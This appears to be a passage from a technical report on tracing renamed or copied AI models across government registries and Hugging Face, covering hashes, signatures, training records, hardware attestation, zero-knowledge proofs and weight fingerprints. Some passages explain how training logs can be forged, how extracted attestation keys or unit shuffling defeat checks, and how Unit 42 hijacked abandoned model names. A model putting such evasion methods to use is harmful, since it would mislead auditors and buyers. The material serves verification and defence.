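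Providers of most high-risk systems, such as software for hiring or credit scoring, must enter themselves and the system in an EU database. That duty won't produce many entries soon, because the 2026 amendments delayed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, according to Mondaq's *Council Of The EU Gives AI Omnibus Final Green Light*. The amendments have been in force since 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The European Commission had wanted to drop registration for systems in sensitive fields that providers judge not to be high-risk. Lawmakers kept that requirement but simplified the form.

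In its original 2024 text, Annex VIII of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to enter its name and contact details in the database, along with the system's trade name, purpose, and status, a short description of its inputs and logic, the countries where it is on sale, and copies of certificates and instructions. The provider must also add any further "unambiguous reference" that allows others to identify and trace the system. The provider could enter a hash there, but a version number would be enough. The annex has no field for the underlying model.

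The Act requires providers to record that information in their technical documentation instead. Under Annex IV, this documentation must describe any pre-trained systems or tools from third parties and how the provider used or modified them. Providers keep the file and show it to authorities on request. An official who already suspects that two hiring products share a model can therefore check their files, but nobody can discover the connection by searching the database.

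Article 25 creates second entries for rebranded systems. Anyone who puts their own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market becomes its provider. If a German staffing company rebrands a French firm's hiring software, the German company takes on the provider's duties, including registration. The database would then show two providers and two trade names for one product. This makes sense for liability, because a customer who bought from the German company needs somebody to hold responsible, but it makes the database a poor way to count models.

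A developer must notify the Commission of a general-purpose model only if it poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must do so within two weeks of the model meeting this criterion, or of learning that it will, and must show that the model meets it. The Commission must publish a list of these models. The Act's documentation rules for general-purpose models also require details such as architecture, number of weights and training methods, but they don't require a hash either.

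The European Commission published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025 that includes a model documentation form. One field is for evidence of the model's authenticity, such as a secure hash if the developer distributes files or an endpoint address if it offers a service. Another is for any earlier general-purpose models that the developer modified. These are the right things to record, but a developer can decline to sign the code, and one that signs keeps the form until the authorities ask for it.

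Under guidelines that the Commission also issued in July 2025, a company that modifies a model becomes a provider, and must document the result as a new model, if its own training used more than a third of the computing that went into the original. For an original that took 3 × 10²⁵ calculations, the cutoff is 10²⁵. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the cutoff is a third of the Act's threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ for a model with systemic risk.

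Robinson estimates that Cursor's own training of Composer 2 used about three times as much computing as the Kimi base, which would put Cursor well over the threshold. Ordinary fine-tuning uses a tiny fraction of the original computing, so most fine-tuned and renamed models would fall far below it. The threshold spares small companies a lot of paperwork, but it also means the Commission has no separate record of the products most likely to be aliases.

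### Hugging Face as an unofficial registry

Most open models are not in any country's official registry, and people look them up on Hugging Face. It has 2.9 million repositories, more than a thousand times the number of China's filings and registrations combined. Uploaders name each entry under their own account, so a mirror on another account gets a different identifier from the original.

Uploaders who name a base model can also specify whether their model is a fine-tune, a quantized version, a merge or an adapter (a small file of extra weights). The site then displays something like a family tree. Most uploaders don't name a base model, so the tree has large gaps.

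Unlike the official registries, Hugging Face automatically computes a hash of every large file and shows it on the file's page. If two accounts upload identical weight files, the files' pages show the same hashes, whatever names the accounts use.

| Registry | What filers enter | Identifier | Must they declare another company's model? | Hash or fingerprint of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, national filing | Service and provider | Filing number | Probably to reviewers; not on the public list | None in the published requirements |
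| China, local registration | Application | Launch number | Yes | None in the published requirements |
| China, algorithm registry | Algorithm, company and role | Filing number | No public field | None in the published requirements |
| New York | Developer | Business names | No | No, but the office can add fields |
| California | Report on the developer's own site | Model name | No | No |
| EU database | Provider and high-risk system | Trade name and a reference the provider chooses | Only in the provider's own technical file | No |
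| EU notification | Model with systemic risk | Model name | On a voluntary form | Optional, on the same form |
| Hugging Face | Repository | Account and repository name | Optional | The site computes file hashes |

### A proposal from 2024

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) appeared after China and the EU had adopted their rules but before New York and California had. It argued that governments knew less about advanced AI than about drugs, chemicals or nuclear material, and proposed that each country keep a registry of its most capable models. Developers would register a model before deploying it and confirm or update the entry twice a year. The threshold would be set above the models available at the time, so only the next generation would have had to register.

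The proposed fields are more detailed than those of any current registry. They include the number of weights, the amount of computing used in training and retraining, the amount and origin of the training data, a description of the architecture, the hardware, security measures and test results. A registrar with this information could rule out many false matches, since two entries with different numbers of weights can't be exact copies. The proposal's summary of the fields doesn't include a hash, a fingerprint or a separate entry for a parent model from another company.

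That omission weakens McKernon and colleagues' plan for enforcement, which would require businesses that use a frontier model to check that it is registered. A business can check only the name its supplier gives, so a supplier could pass off an unregistered model under a registered model's name. They also proposed grouping models into families, with full records only for the most capable members. This would link one developer's versions and sizes of a model, but it wouldn't link a model to a copy that another company had renamed.

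They also wanted to keep the registry minimal and protect trade secrets. A hash fits both aims because it takes one line and reveals nothing about the weights.

### Numbering the ship

Shipping had a similar problem because a ship can quickly change its name, owner and flag, and each change can create a new record in another country's register. The International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, therefore runs a scheme that gives a seagoing merchant ship a seven-digit number, which stays with the hull until the ship is scrapped. Larger ships must carry the number as a permanent marking. The last digit helps catch typing errors. To check the number 9074729, an official multiplies the first six digits by 7, 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2 and adds the results. The total is 139, and its last digit must match the last digit of the ship's number.

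McKernon and colleagues cite the American database of unique medical device identifiers as a way to track devices precisely. But those identifiers belong to the company whose label is on the product, so if two companies sell the same thermometer under their own brands, it gets two identifiers. Chinese filing numbers work more like these device identifiers than like ship identifiers.

An AI registry modeled on ship registries would assign a number to each set of weights when it was first registered. Every later entry that used those weights would have to include that number, no matter who filed it. A fine-tuned model would get a new number and a reference to the model it was derived from. China's registration track already does some of this for applications that call a filed model.

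False filings are harder to detect in an AI registry than in a ship registry. A ship is in one place, and an inspector can read the number on its hull and compare its dimensions with the record. Model weights carry no such number and can be on a thousand servers at once, so a filer who falsely claims to have trained a new model will get a new registration number unless the registry can recognize the old model. To do that, the registry needs the weight files, or at least a measurement of them, to compare with earlier entries. Filers could run the measuring software themselves and keep their weights private, but a dishonest filer could run it on a different model.

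### How one model gets several entries

Suppose a Chinese company, A, trains a large model and publishes the weights. It sells the model to consumers through an app and to businesses as a service. The algorithm registry records the company's role, so A files there twice, as Baidu did. The app also needs a national filing, which goes on a separate list. A already has three filing numbers for one model.

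If Company B downloads Company A's weights and hosts them unchanged under a new name, B needs its own national filing because it runs the model itself. The public list won't connect that filing to A.

Company C fine-tunes the weights but tells its provincial office that it only calls A's service, because registration is easier than a full filing. Sabio lists this misdescription among the common mistakes that delay applications. If the office doesn't notice, C's entry will list A's filing number for weights that A never filed.

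B then builds hiring software on the model and sells it in France, and a German company rebrands the software. Once the high-risk rules apply, both companies must register as providers, but neither has to name the model in the EU database. If A used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train the model and offers it in Europe, the Commission also receives a notification under A's name. New York might list A as a developer without recording what it developed.

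One training run now has eight official entries under four company names, not counting New York or any mirrors on Hugging Face, and no number appears in all eight. Only C has broken a rule. An official could catch it by putting the same questions to the unfiltered test accounts of A and C, but would first need a reason to doubt an entry that appears to declare its source.

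## File hashes, signatures and training records

The easiest way to catch a renamed model is to compare hashes of the weight files, such as the SHA-256 hashes on Hugging Face's file pages. A SHA-256 hash is a 256-bit value computed from the entire file. Nobody has published a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so a match means that two entries have the same weight file.

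Matching file hashes don't show which company had the file first, who trained the model, or whether either company's product runs it. Changing one bit in a two-terabyte file is enough to change its hash, so a mismatch shows only that the files are not identical.

Exact copies are still common. In *Towards Efficient LLM Storage Reduction via Tensor Deduplication and Delta Compression*, Wang, Lan and colleagues (2025) found that 1,182,818 of 5,688,779 model files on Hugging Face were exact duplicates. A third of the repositories contained at least one, often because someone had re-uploaded an unmodified file. An investigator should check which file matched, since two repositories may share only a vocabulary or settings file. File hashes also miss most relatives of a model, because fine-tuning changes the weight file and more than 99 percent of the language models in the same survey were fine-tunes.

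### Hashing each table of weights

Suppose a company publishes a small checkpoint as one file containing four tables of weights, or tensors: a table for words (E), two layers (A and B) and an output table (O). The file stores each number in BF16, a 16-bit format. An investigator hashes the whole file, then hashes the numbers in each tensor separately, and does the same for seven versions that other people made.

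| Version | Does the whole-file hash match? | Matching tensor hashes |
|---|---|---|
| Renamed copy | Yes | 4 of 4 |
| Same tensors split across two files | No | 4 of 4 |
| Converted from PyTorch's format to safetensors without rounding | No | 4 of 4 |
| 16-bit numbers converted to 32-bit | No | 0 of 4, or 4 of 4 after converting back |
| Quantized to 4 bits | No | 0 of 4 |
| Lightly fine-tuned, with E and A frozen | No | 2 of 4 |
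| Lightly fine-tuned throughout | No | Usually 0 of 4 |

Splitting a model file leaves no single file with the original bytes, but the tensors remain intact. They are easy to find because the popular safetensors and GGUF formats begin with a header that lists each tensor's name, shape, number format and position.

Converting BF16 to the standard 32-bit format adds 16 zero bits to the end of each number. The investigator can remove them and recover the original hashes. Quantization discards information, so the investigator can't recover the original from the 4-bit version. But an investigator who has the original can quantize it with the same software and settings and check whether the result matches the suspect file. The test may fail if the software version differs even slightly.

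Tensor hashes catch some fine-tunes because people often freeze part of a model to save compute. *TensorDex* (2026) points out that changing one byte of a file changes its whole-file hash, but tensor hashes still match for identical layers. They should also reveal a borrowed component, such as the frozen audio encoder in Naver's Omni model, if its weights are still in the original number format. They would not have linked Composer 2 to Kimi K2.5, because Cursor updated every weight. Shuffling a model's internal units would also prevent a match.

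A registry can combine the tensor hashes into one by arranging them in a Merkle tree. It puts the tensors in a fixed order, say E, A, B, O, then hashes the hashes in pairs until one remains:

p = H(H(E), H(A)), q = H(H(B), H(O)), root = H(p, q)

The renamed, split and reformatted versions have the same root because their tensors are the same and the order doesn't depend on the files. A whole-file hash would have matched only the renamed copy. The partly frozen fine-tune has a different root, but p still matches, so the investigator can tell that E and A are unchanged.

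Keeping the individual hashes as well would be sensible. The hashes for a model with 300 tensors take up less than 10 kilobytes, and they still match if someone renames the tensors and so changes their order. But the investigator should ignore small tensors that contain only zeros or ones, because unrelated models can have identical ones.

### Searching public hashes

SHA-Index, a community project, searches for duplicate weight files across Hugging Face without downloading them. The site's storage system records each large file's SHA-256 hash in a small pointer file. SHA-Index reads these pointer files and looks for the same hash elsewhere. When it finds several copies, it treats the repository with the earliest timestamp as the original source.

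This rule is convenient but can credit the wrong developer. Someone may upload a leaked model before its owner does, or copy to Hugging Face a model that first appeared on another site. The earliest upload is a good starting point for an investigation, but it doesn't prove who made the model.

A catalog with good hashes can still miss aliases if it groups entries by name first. Palo Alto Networks' *Manage AI Model Versions Using Content-Based Fingerprinting* describes a product that recognizes the same files on Amazon's, Google's or Hugging Face's servers. But if a customer scans those files under two display names, the product records them as two separate models. To find aliases, a registry has to search for each new hash under every existing name.

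### What a signature adds

A hash alone doesn't identify anyone, but a developer can sign it to link it to themselves. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released the first stable version of its model-signing software in April 2025 (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*). It made the signature format a standard two months later (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*). The software hashes every file in the model's folder and lists the hashes in a manifest, which the developer signs with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, hash the files again, and compare the results with the manifest.

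Developers who don't want to look after a key for years can use Sigstore, a set of signing tools that ties each signature to an online identity, such as a company login, and records it in a public log. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows that anyone checking the model must specify the identity they expect and the login provider that should confirm it. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped lead the project, reports that NVIDIA's model catalog and Google's Kaggle are adopting the standard.

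A valid signature shows that the signer vouched for those exact files, but not that the signer made the model. If Company B downloads Company A's weights, renames them and signs the result, B's signature will pass every check. The log may show that A signed the same weight file three months earlier, which is evidence that A had it first, but A could still have taken it from a third company that never signed it. Google also notes that its assurances about signed models hold only if nobody has compromised the training infrastructure.

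Signatures are better at catching the reverse problem, where a familiar name leads to different weights. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, registered abandoned Hugging Face account names and uploaded replacement models under them. Google's and Microsoft's AI platforms deployed the replacements because they looked up the models by name. The replacements would have failed a check for the original developer's signature. Unit 42 recommends requesting a specific saved revision of a model instead of whatever its name currently leads to.

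The signature doesn't cover a model's ancestry either, so some developers want to attach a model bill of materials. A contributor to the signing project, ralphbean, includes training datasets in this list and distinguishes it from a build record, which describes how the model was made. In ralphbean's *Model Transfer and Attestation Lifecycle*, each document refers to the model's root hash, so it stays tied to the right weights as the model moves between sites.

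The bill would be most useful if it also listed parent models by root hash. A buyer could then search for Kimi K2.5's hash and find Composer 2, even though their own hashes differ. The vendor still writes the bill and can leave a parent out, but a buyer who later discovers the omission has a signed false statement to complain about rather than just an empty field.

### Training records as evidence of separate origin

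The most direct evidence of where a model's weights came from is a record of its training, which Upstage used to defend itself against an accusation of copying in the Korean competition. A large training run normally leaves a log of the model's error over time, a series of intermediate checkpoints, and the random seed that produced the starting weights. Someone who copied a finished model would have to forge these records.

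An investigator can regenerate the starting weights from the seed and compare them with the first checkpoint. Early checkpoints should perform badly and should not resemble the alleged parent. The investigator can then repeat short stretches of training from a few saved checkpoints and check whether each leads to the next saved checkpoint.

Jia and colleagues turned this last check into a formal method, proof-of-learning, in 2021. As *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) defines it, the developer keeps a log of checkpoints θᵢ and the data xᵢ used at each step. If g is the training rule and d measures the distance between two sets of weights, the log is valid when every step satisfies

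d(θᵢ₊₁, g(θᵢ, xᵢ)) ≤ ε

The tolerance ε is necessary because the same training step can give slightly different results on different hardware, but forgers can exploit it. Suppose ε is 0.5 and the stolen weights are at a distance of 100 from some random starting point. A forger can divide the straight line between them into 200 equal steps and claim a learning rate of zero, so that training leaves the weights unchanged and g(θᵢ, xᵢ) = θᵢ. Each logged set of weights is then exactly 0.5 from the recomputed one, so the whole log passes. A verifier would reject a learning rate of zero, but that requires an extra rule, and researchers have also found ways around more careful rules.

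*Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) introduced forgeries that work under different verification settings and need a fraction of the computation of earlier ones. It concluded that nobody can build a provably secure version without a better understanding of how training works. Another approach looks for statistical signs of honest training, such as smaller jumps between checkpoints. *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* (2024) tested this approach on a small image classifier and found that a forged record scored better than the honest one, with a largest jump of 0.019 compared with 0.021.

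Choi and colleagues proposed a stricter method, proof-of-training-data, in 2023. It fixes the starting weights and the order of the data, and tests whether the checkpoints have memorized the data the developer claims to have used. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) cautions that Choi and colleagues tested the method only against single attacks, not combinations of them.

Cryptographic proofs of training could remove the need to trust such signs, but so far they cover very little training at a time. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports that generating a proof for a challenge of 512 tokens (words or parts of words) takes 130.6 seconds on a model with 13 billion weights. Committing to the weights takes roughly another half hour. Developers train large models on trillions of tokens, so this method could at best spot-check a training run.

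Training records are still useful evidence despite these attacks, because fooling an investigator with access to staff, computing bills and data is harder than passing an automated test. A developer can make its records much more convincing by publishing hashes of its checkpoints in a dated public log during training. Suppose the log includes the hash of a half-trained checkpoint from March, and the alleged parent came out in May. The developer can give the March checkpoint to the investigator, who hashes it and compares the result with the log. If they match, copying is plausible only if the parent leaked early or the developer switched to the parent's weights later. A switch would show up as a sudden jump in the weights between later checkpoints. The hashes reveal nothing about the weights, but a developer can't add them after an accusation.

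### Attesting the model behind an endpoint

A company could register one checkpoint and run another, and its customers would never see either file. Participants in the *AViD Workshop 2026* singled out proof of which model version is running as feasible with current methods and commercially useful. Such proof would let an auditor confirm that customers are getting the model that outside evaluators tested.

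Hardware attestation is currently the more practical method. Some processors can run software in a protected area that the machine's operator can't normally read or alter. When the software starts, the processor computes a hash of it and signs a report with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. On the servers that *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes, the main processor and the GPU each produce a report, and a customer can check both before sending any data.

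The signed report covers what was present at startup, but the weights normally load later. Tinfoil (2026), a company that hosts models this way, builds a Merkle tree over the disk image that holds the weights and includes the tree's root in the startup settings, so the signed report covers the root. Whenever the server reads a block of weights, the operating system checks it against the tree and returns an error if any bit is wrong.

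Tinfoil's tree adds about 0.8 percent to the storage, and preparing the 554-gigabyte Kimi K2 took 13 minutes and 25 seconds. Loading a model takes about 80 percent longer, but the model answers at full speed once it is in the GPU's memory. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) cites an overhead for the protected mode itself of under 7 percent for a model with 8 billion weights and almost none for one with 70 billion.

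Tinfoil doesn't recheck the weights after they reach the GPU. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) proposes hashing the weights on the GPU, which would make repeated checks fast enough to run throughout the model's life.

If two products' reports contain the same root, the products are running from identical disk images. This comparison works even if the weights are secret. Different roots don't prove the weights differ, because Tinfoil's tree covers blocks of a disk rather than tensors, so repackaging the same weights gives a new root. This matters less for a public model, since anyone can build the image from the published files with Tinfoil's software and check whether the root matches.

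Physical access is a serious weakness because the server's owner may be the one under suspicion. SecurityWeek describes an attack called TEE.fail, in which researchers placed a device between a server's processor and its memory and extracted the keys that sign attestation reports. With those keys, an operator could run any model outside the protected area and still present a convincing report. Intel (2025) considers such physical attacks outside the scope of its technology's protections. An attestation is therefore more persuasive when an independent cloud company controls the building. The customer must also check that the report applies to the connection carrying their questions, because the operator could otherwise attest one server and answer from another.

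### Proving which weights produced an answer

A zero-knowledge proof can show mathematically that particular weights produced an answer, without requiring the customer to trust a chip or its owner. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them, and then sends a proof with the answer. The customer can check the proof without seeing the weights.

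Until recently this was far too slow for a large model. *DiFR* (2025) cites a proving time of 803 seconds for a single pass through a model with 13 billion weights. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype tested on Meta's 400-billion-weight Llama 4 Maverick. It processes about 110 tokens per second on one GPU, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). Each proof is 18.78 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to check. An earlier system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens on the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). At its reported rate, FlashProve would process the same number of tokens in about nine seconds.

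That is still 72 to 94 times the GPU time of ordinary processing, and FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens. It also proves the output of a modified model that calculates with whole numbers, whereas commercial services use floating-point numbers, which are rounded differently on different machines. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that Anthropic's researchers compared 192 ordinary replies with the whole-number model's preferred words, and none matched at every position. A provider would therefore have to serve the modified version to prove its replies under the strict rule, and even an honest provider that didn't would fail the check.

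Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, accepts that condition and proves the computation of whole replies, including the random choices between words. Proving a 4,096-token request on a 32-billion-weight Qwen model took 92.5 seconds and cost 6.4 cents, or about $16 per million tokens on top of the cost of running the model. The whole-number version of the model chose the same next token as the original at 86.3 percent of positions. The proofs gradually leak information about the weights, and about 19,000 proofs would reveal them, so Sable suits auditors of models whose weights are already public.

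Other designs check only part of the calculation. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) leaves the provider's normal floating-point model in place and proves randomly chosen pieces of its work. If a fraction σ of the pieces is wrong, k random checks catch at least one with probability 1 − (1 − σ)ᵏ. If half are wrong, ten checks catch at least one 99.9 percent of the time. That is enough to catch a provider that sends a question to a cheaper model, because nearly every piece would be wrong. But the default settings tolerate errors in just under half the work, and a proof for a model with only 0.6 billion weights took 450 seconds of GPU time.

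*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a much faster method. The server commits to all its intermediate results in 5.8 milliseconds, then reveals a few for checking. A full proof with the older zkLLM system took 388 seconds. The revealed material includes some of the weights, which the owner of a closed model might not accept. Statistical tests of a model's answers need even less computation, but they give probabilities instead of proof.

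These proofs don't necessarily reveal that two registered models are the same. FlashProve's commitment hides the weights by mixing in random data, so two companies could commit to the same model and publish different values. Each could then truthfully prove that its answers came from its own registered model. Sable's commitment is an ordinary Merkle root that anyone can recompute from a public checkpoint, so the same weights can be recognized under another name. A registry that accepts commitments that hide the weights would need filers to privately provide the tensor hashes and proof that those hashes belong to the committed weights.

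## Fingerprints taken from the weights

A file hash stops matching as soon as someone fine-tunes or quantizes a model, so an investigator needs a fingerprint to recognize an altered copy. Fingerprints work because a fine-tuned model's weights stay close to its parent's, while two models trained from scratch end up with unrelated weights even if they share an architecture.

### Why separate training runs give unrelated weights

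A developer who trains a model from scratch first fills its tables with random numbers. Two long lists of random numbers centered on zero typically have a cosine similarity within about 1/√n of zero, where n is the length of each list. For a table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, that is about 0.0002. Training two models from scratch changes their numbers, but each model builds on the ones it started with. The unit that learns to respond to dates might be number 12 in one model and number 3,407 in the other, because training doesn't favor any position.

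In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) tested for a connection between two separately trained models that were as alike as they could make them. They trained the seven-billion-parameter OLMo architecture twice on the same text, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the text. They compared the two models at four points in training, the last after 18 billion tokens, and found no convincing sign of a connection at any of them.

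Fine-tuning starts from a trained model's weights and usually changes them in small steps. If the total change is a tenth as large as the original weights and perpendicular to them, the cosine similarity between the old and new weights is 1/√(1 + 0.1²), or about 0.995. Even a perpendicular change as large as the original weights would leave the similarity at about 0.71.

In *HuRef*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that the direction of a model's weights barely changes once pretraining has converged, even if developers continue pretraining or train the model on human feedback. When they trained a model with an added penalty that pushed its weights away from the original direction, its abilities quickly deteriorated. It is therefore hard to retrain a stolen model until it no longer resembles the original. Rearranging its weights is much easier, and several of the measures below are designed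 to handle that.

### Cosine similarity and HuRef's invariant terms

The simplest fingerprint is the list of weights itself. An investigator writes out each model's tables as one long list, a for the first model and b for the second, and calculates

cos(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σ aᵢ² × √Σ bᵢ²)

The two models must have tables of the same shape. The score lies between −1 and 1. Zeng and colleagues got high scores when they compared Meta's LLaMA-7B with its descendants, such as Alpaca and Vicuna, and scores near zero for independently trained models. Bin Adil and Aamir compared a 4-bit version of Mistral-7B with the original and got a score of 0.998. An unrelated model of the same shape scored 0.003.

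Reordering a model's units makes this comparison fail. In the earlier two-layer example, W had the rows (1, 2) and (3, −1), and V was (5, 7). Swapping the two units doesn't change what the layers compute, but the cosine similarity between the old and new W is only 2/15, or about 0.13. Multiplying the tables together avoids the problem, because the product VW is 5 × (1, 2) + 7 × (3, −1) = (26, 3) both before and after the swap.

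HuRef uses the same trick on transformers, the architecture of nearly all current language models. A transformer layer has an attention part, which determines how much each word draws on the other words and what it takes from them. It uses four tables: query (W_Q), key (W_K), value (W_V) and output (W_O). In the basic design, someone can multiply the query table by any invertible table C and undo the change in the key table:

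(W_Q C)(C⁻¹ W_Kᵀ) = W_Q W_Kᵀ

Both tables look different, but the model's answers stay the same because they depend only on the product. Someone could also reorder the columns of the word table X, which turns each word into a list of numbers, and adjust the other tables to match. HuRef therefore puts X on both sides and gets three terms that survive all of these rearrangements:

X W_Q W_Kᵀ Xᵀ,  X W_V W_O Xᵀ,  X W₁ W₂ Xᵀ

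W₁ and W₂ are the tables of the feed-forward part, which processes each word separately. X contains only a fixed selection of words, so each term is a square table with one row and one column per selected word. The investigator computes the terms for both models and compares them by cosine similarity. The result means the same as before, but a simple shuffle no longer lowers it.

The terms reveal information about the weights, so Zeng and colleagues convert them into pictures of dogs that a company can publish. Models with the same base should produce similar dogs. In a test, 72 college-educated people each answered 51 questions, and 94.74 percent of their answers were correct. The company also publishes a zero-knowledge proof that it made the picture from the model it committed to. A registry could use this method for models whose weights are secret. But the image generator sometimes produces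 similar dogs for different models, so similar pictures should only prompt a closer comparison.

### The spread of weights across layers

Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, proposed a much cruder fingerprint that doesn't need tables of the same shape. For each layer l, they calculate the standard deviation σₗ of the weights in a table, which measures how widely the weights spread around their average. Across all layers, this gives a curve with one point per layer. They subtract the curve's average, divide by its own standard deviation to get zₗ, and correlate the curves of models A and B:

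r = (1/L) Σ zₗᴬ zₗᴮ

L is the number of layers. If one model has fewer layers, interpolation stretches its curve. Each model has four curves, one each for the query, key, value and output tables, and comparing two models gives a correlation between −1 and 1 for each table. A high correlation means the weights spread relatively widely at the same depths in both models.

Reordering the weights in a table doesn't change their standard deviation. But the curve reduces millions of weights to a single number per layer, and smooth curves correlate easily. The sequences (1, 2, 3, 4) and (1, 3, 2, 4) have a correlation of 0.8 because both tend to rise. Unrelated models therefore often score well above zero, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing what unrelated pairs get. The curves are also easy to alter on purpose. Doubling the query table in one layer and halving the key table in the same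 layer leaves the attention calculation unchanged but moves that layer's point on both the query and key curves.

### Singular values

A table of weights stretches some inputs more than others. Its singular values list how much it stretches them along each of its main directions, from the largest to the smallest. Mathematically, they are the square roots of the eigenvalues of WᵀW. If someone rotates the table's outputs with a rotation R, then

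(RW)ᵀ(RW) = WᵀRᵀRW = WᵀW

because RᵀR is the identity. The singular values are therefore the same. For example, a table with the rows (3, 0) and (0, 1) has singular values 3 and 1. After a quarter turn its rows are (0, −1) and (3, 0). The cosine similarity between the two tables is 0, but the singular values are still 3 and 1. Reordering is a special kind of rotation in this sense, so it doesn't change them either.

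Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Ghost in the Transformer*, built a fingerprint called GhostSpec from this idea. They take the singular values of W_Q W_Kᵀ and W_V W_O in each layer, because a disguise that stretches the separate tables cancels out in these products. They keep the largest values, rescale them to run from 0 to 1, and calculate the average squared difference between two layers:

d = (1/r) Σ (sᵢᴬ − sᵢᴮ)²

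Here r is the number of values kept. If the models have different numbers of layers, an algorithm finds the best matching sequence of layers and penalizes gaps. A formula then converts the average distance into a score that is higher for more similar models.

The large singular values are useful because fine-tuning mostly changes the small ones, according to earlier work that Wang and colleagues cite. But singular values leave out the directions of the stretching, which hold most of the differences between models. Two random tables of the same size and overall scale have nearly identical singular values, so models can be distinguished only by the pattern that training adds. That pattern isn't always distinctive enough. In comparisons with Llama-2-7B, an exact disguised copy scored 0.976 and the unrelated Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.000, but OPT-6.7B, also unrelated, scored 0.50.

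### Comparing internal activity

A different approach is to run both models on the same inputs and compare the numbers inside them, known as activations. In Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *REEF*, the inputs are 200 samples from a question set called TruthfulQA. The investigator records the activations at one layer of each model in a table with a row per sample, X for the first model and Y for the second. REEF then calculates K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ. These have 200 rows and 200 columns, and show how similarly each model represents every pair of samples. After centering K and L so that their rows and columns average zero, REEF computes their centered kernel alignment, or CKA:

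CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / (√Σ Kᵢⱼ² × √Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

This is a cosine similarity between the two centered tables, and it ranges from 0 to 1. A high score means samples that are similar in one model also tend to be similar in the other. The two models can have different numbers of units because K and L are still the same size. Reordering the units with a permutation P does not change the score, because (XP)(XP)ᵀ = XPPᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ.

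Zhang and colleagues reported an average score of 0.96 between Llama-2-7B and models derived from it, and 0.24 for unrelated models. Later work doesn't support such a wide gap. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, applied the formula to two unrelated sets of random numbers, with 200 samples and 8,192 dimensions, and got 0.976. With so many dimensions and so few samples, each sample resembles only itself, so K and L are both large on the diagonal and small elsewhere. A corrected version of the formula gave 0.001.

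Unrelated models can still score as similar after the correction, because separately trained models learn to organize their inputs in similar ways. Tang and colleagues measured corrected scores of 0.61 to 0.80 among seven unrelated language models. When they replaced all the weights with random ones, the average fell from 0.69 to 0.46, so training accounted for much of the resemblance. In a related comparison, the base version of Qwen3-1.7B scored higher against the base version of Qwen2.5-7B (0.685) than against its own instruction-tuned version (0.674).

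They then tested six methods on 56 models from seven families, treating a score of at least 0.5 as a match. The methods were plain cosine similarity, HuRef's terms, REEF, their own method, and two more activation methods, CREF and AttnDiff. CREF compares how models respond along directions that represent particular concepts, and AttnDiff compares how their attention shifts between conflicting prompts.

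| Method | Related pairs matched | Unrelated pairs wrongly matched | Average score, related pairs | Average score, unrelated pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine of all weights | 91.7% | 0% | 0.91 | 0.03 |
| HuRef's invariant terms | 93.9% | 0% | 0.93 | 0.00 |
| TrFP | 100% | 0% | 0.89 | 0.25 |
| AttnDiff | 100% | 71.4% | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| CREF | 100% | 97.9% | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| REEF | 100% | 100% | 0.89 | 0.73 |

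At that threshold, REEF matched every pair of models, related or not, so its result was useless. Its scores are still somewhat informative when an investigator compares candidates instead of applying a fixed cutoff. In a separate test of 34 models, *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) found that REEF ranked the right candidate first in 15 of 22 cases and among the top three in 21.

TrFP, the method Tang and colleagues designed, measures how much each layer changes the activations instead of comparing the activations themselves. If h is the list of activations entering a layer and h′ is the list leaving it, one of its three measurements is

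ρ = |h′ − h| / |h|

The other two measurements are the change in ρ from one layer to the next and the total distance from the starting point. TrFP takes all three for every layer and sample, standardizes them, and calculates a cosine similarity between models. Its perfect result is encouraging, but it comes from the method's designers, and the 672 unrelated pairs come from only seven families, so they are less varied than one might expect from that many pairs.

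*FNF* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) uses a technique from brain imaging to find groups of units that become active together. It then checks whether the activity of these groups rises and falls in the same order in two models over a text. Llama-2-7B and its chat version scored 0.95. The method also links Qwen models of different sizes. This helps identify a brand but doesn't establish that one model was derived from another, since a developer may train each size separately.

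All of these activation methods require the investigator to run both models, which takes suitable hardware if the models are large. The weight comparisons above only require reading the models' files.

### A test with exact odds

Every score so far needs a threshold, which someone has to choose by comparing unrelated models. Zhu and colleagues avoid this by testing the hypothesis that the two models came from independent random starting weights. Their test produces a p-value, the probability of a resemblance at least as strong as the one observed if the hypothesis is true.

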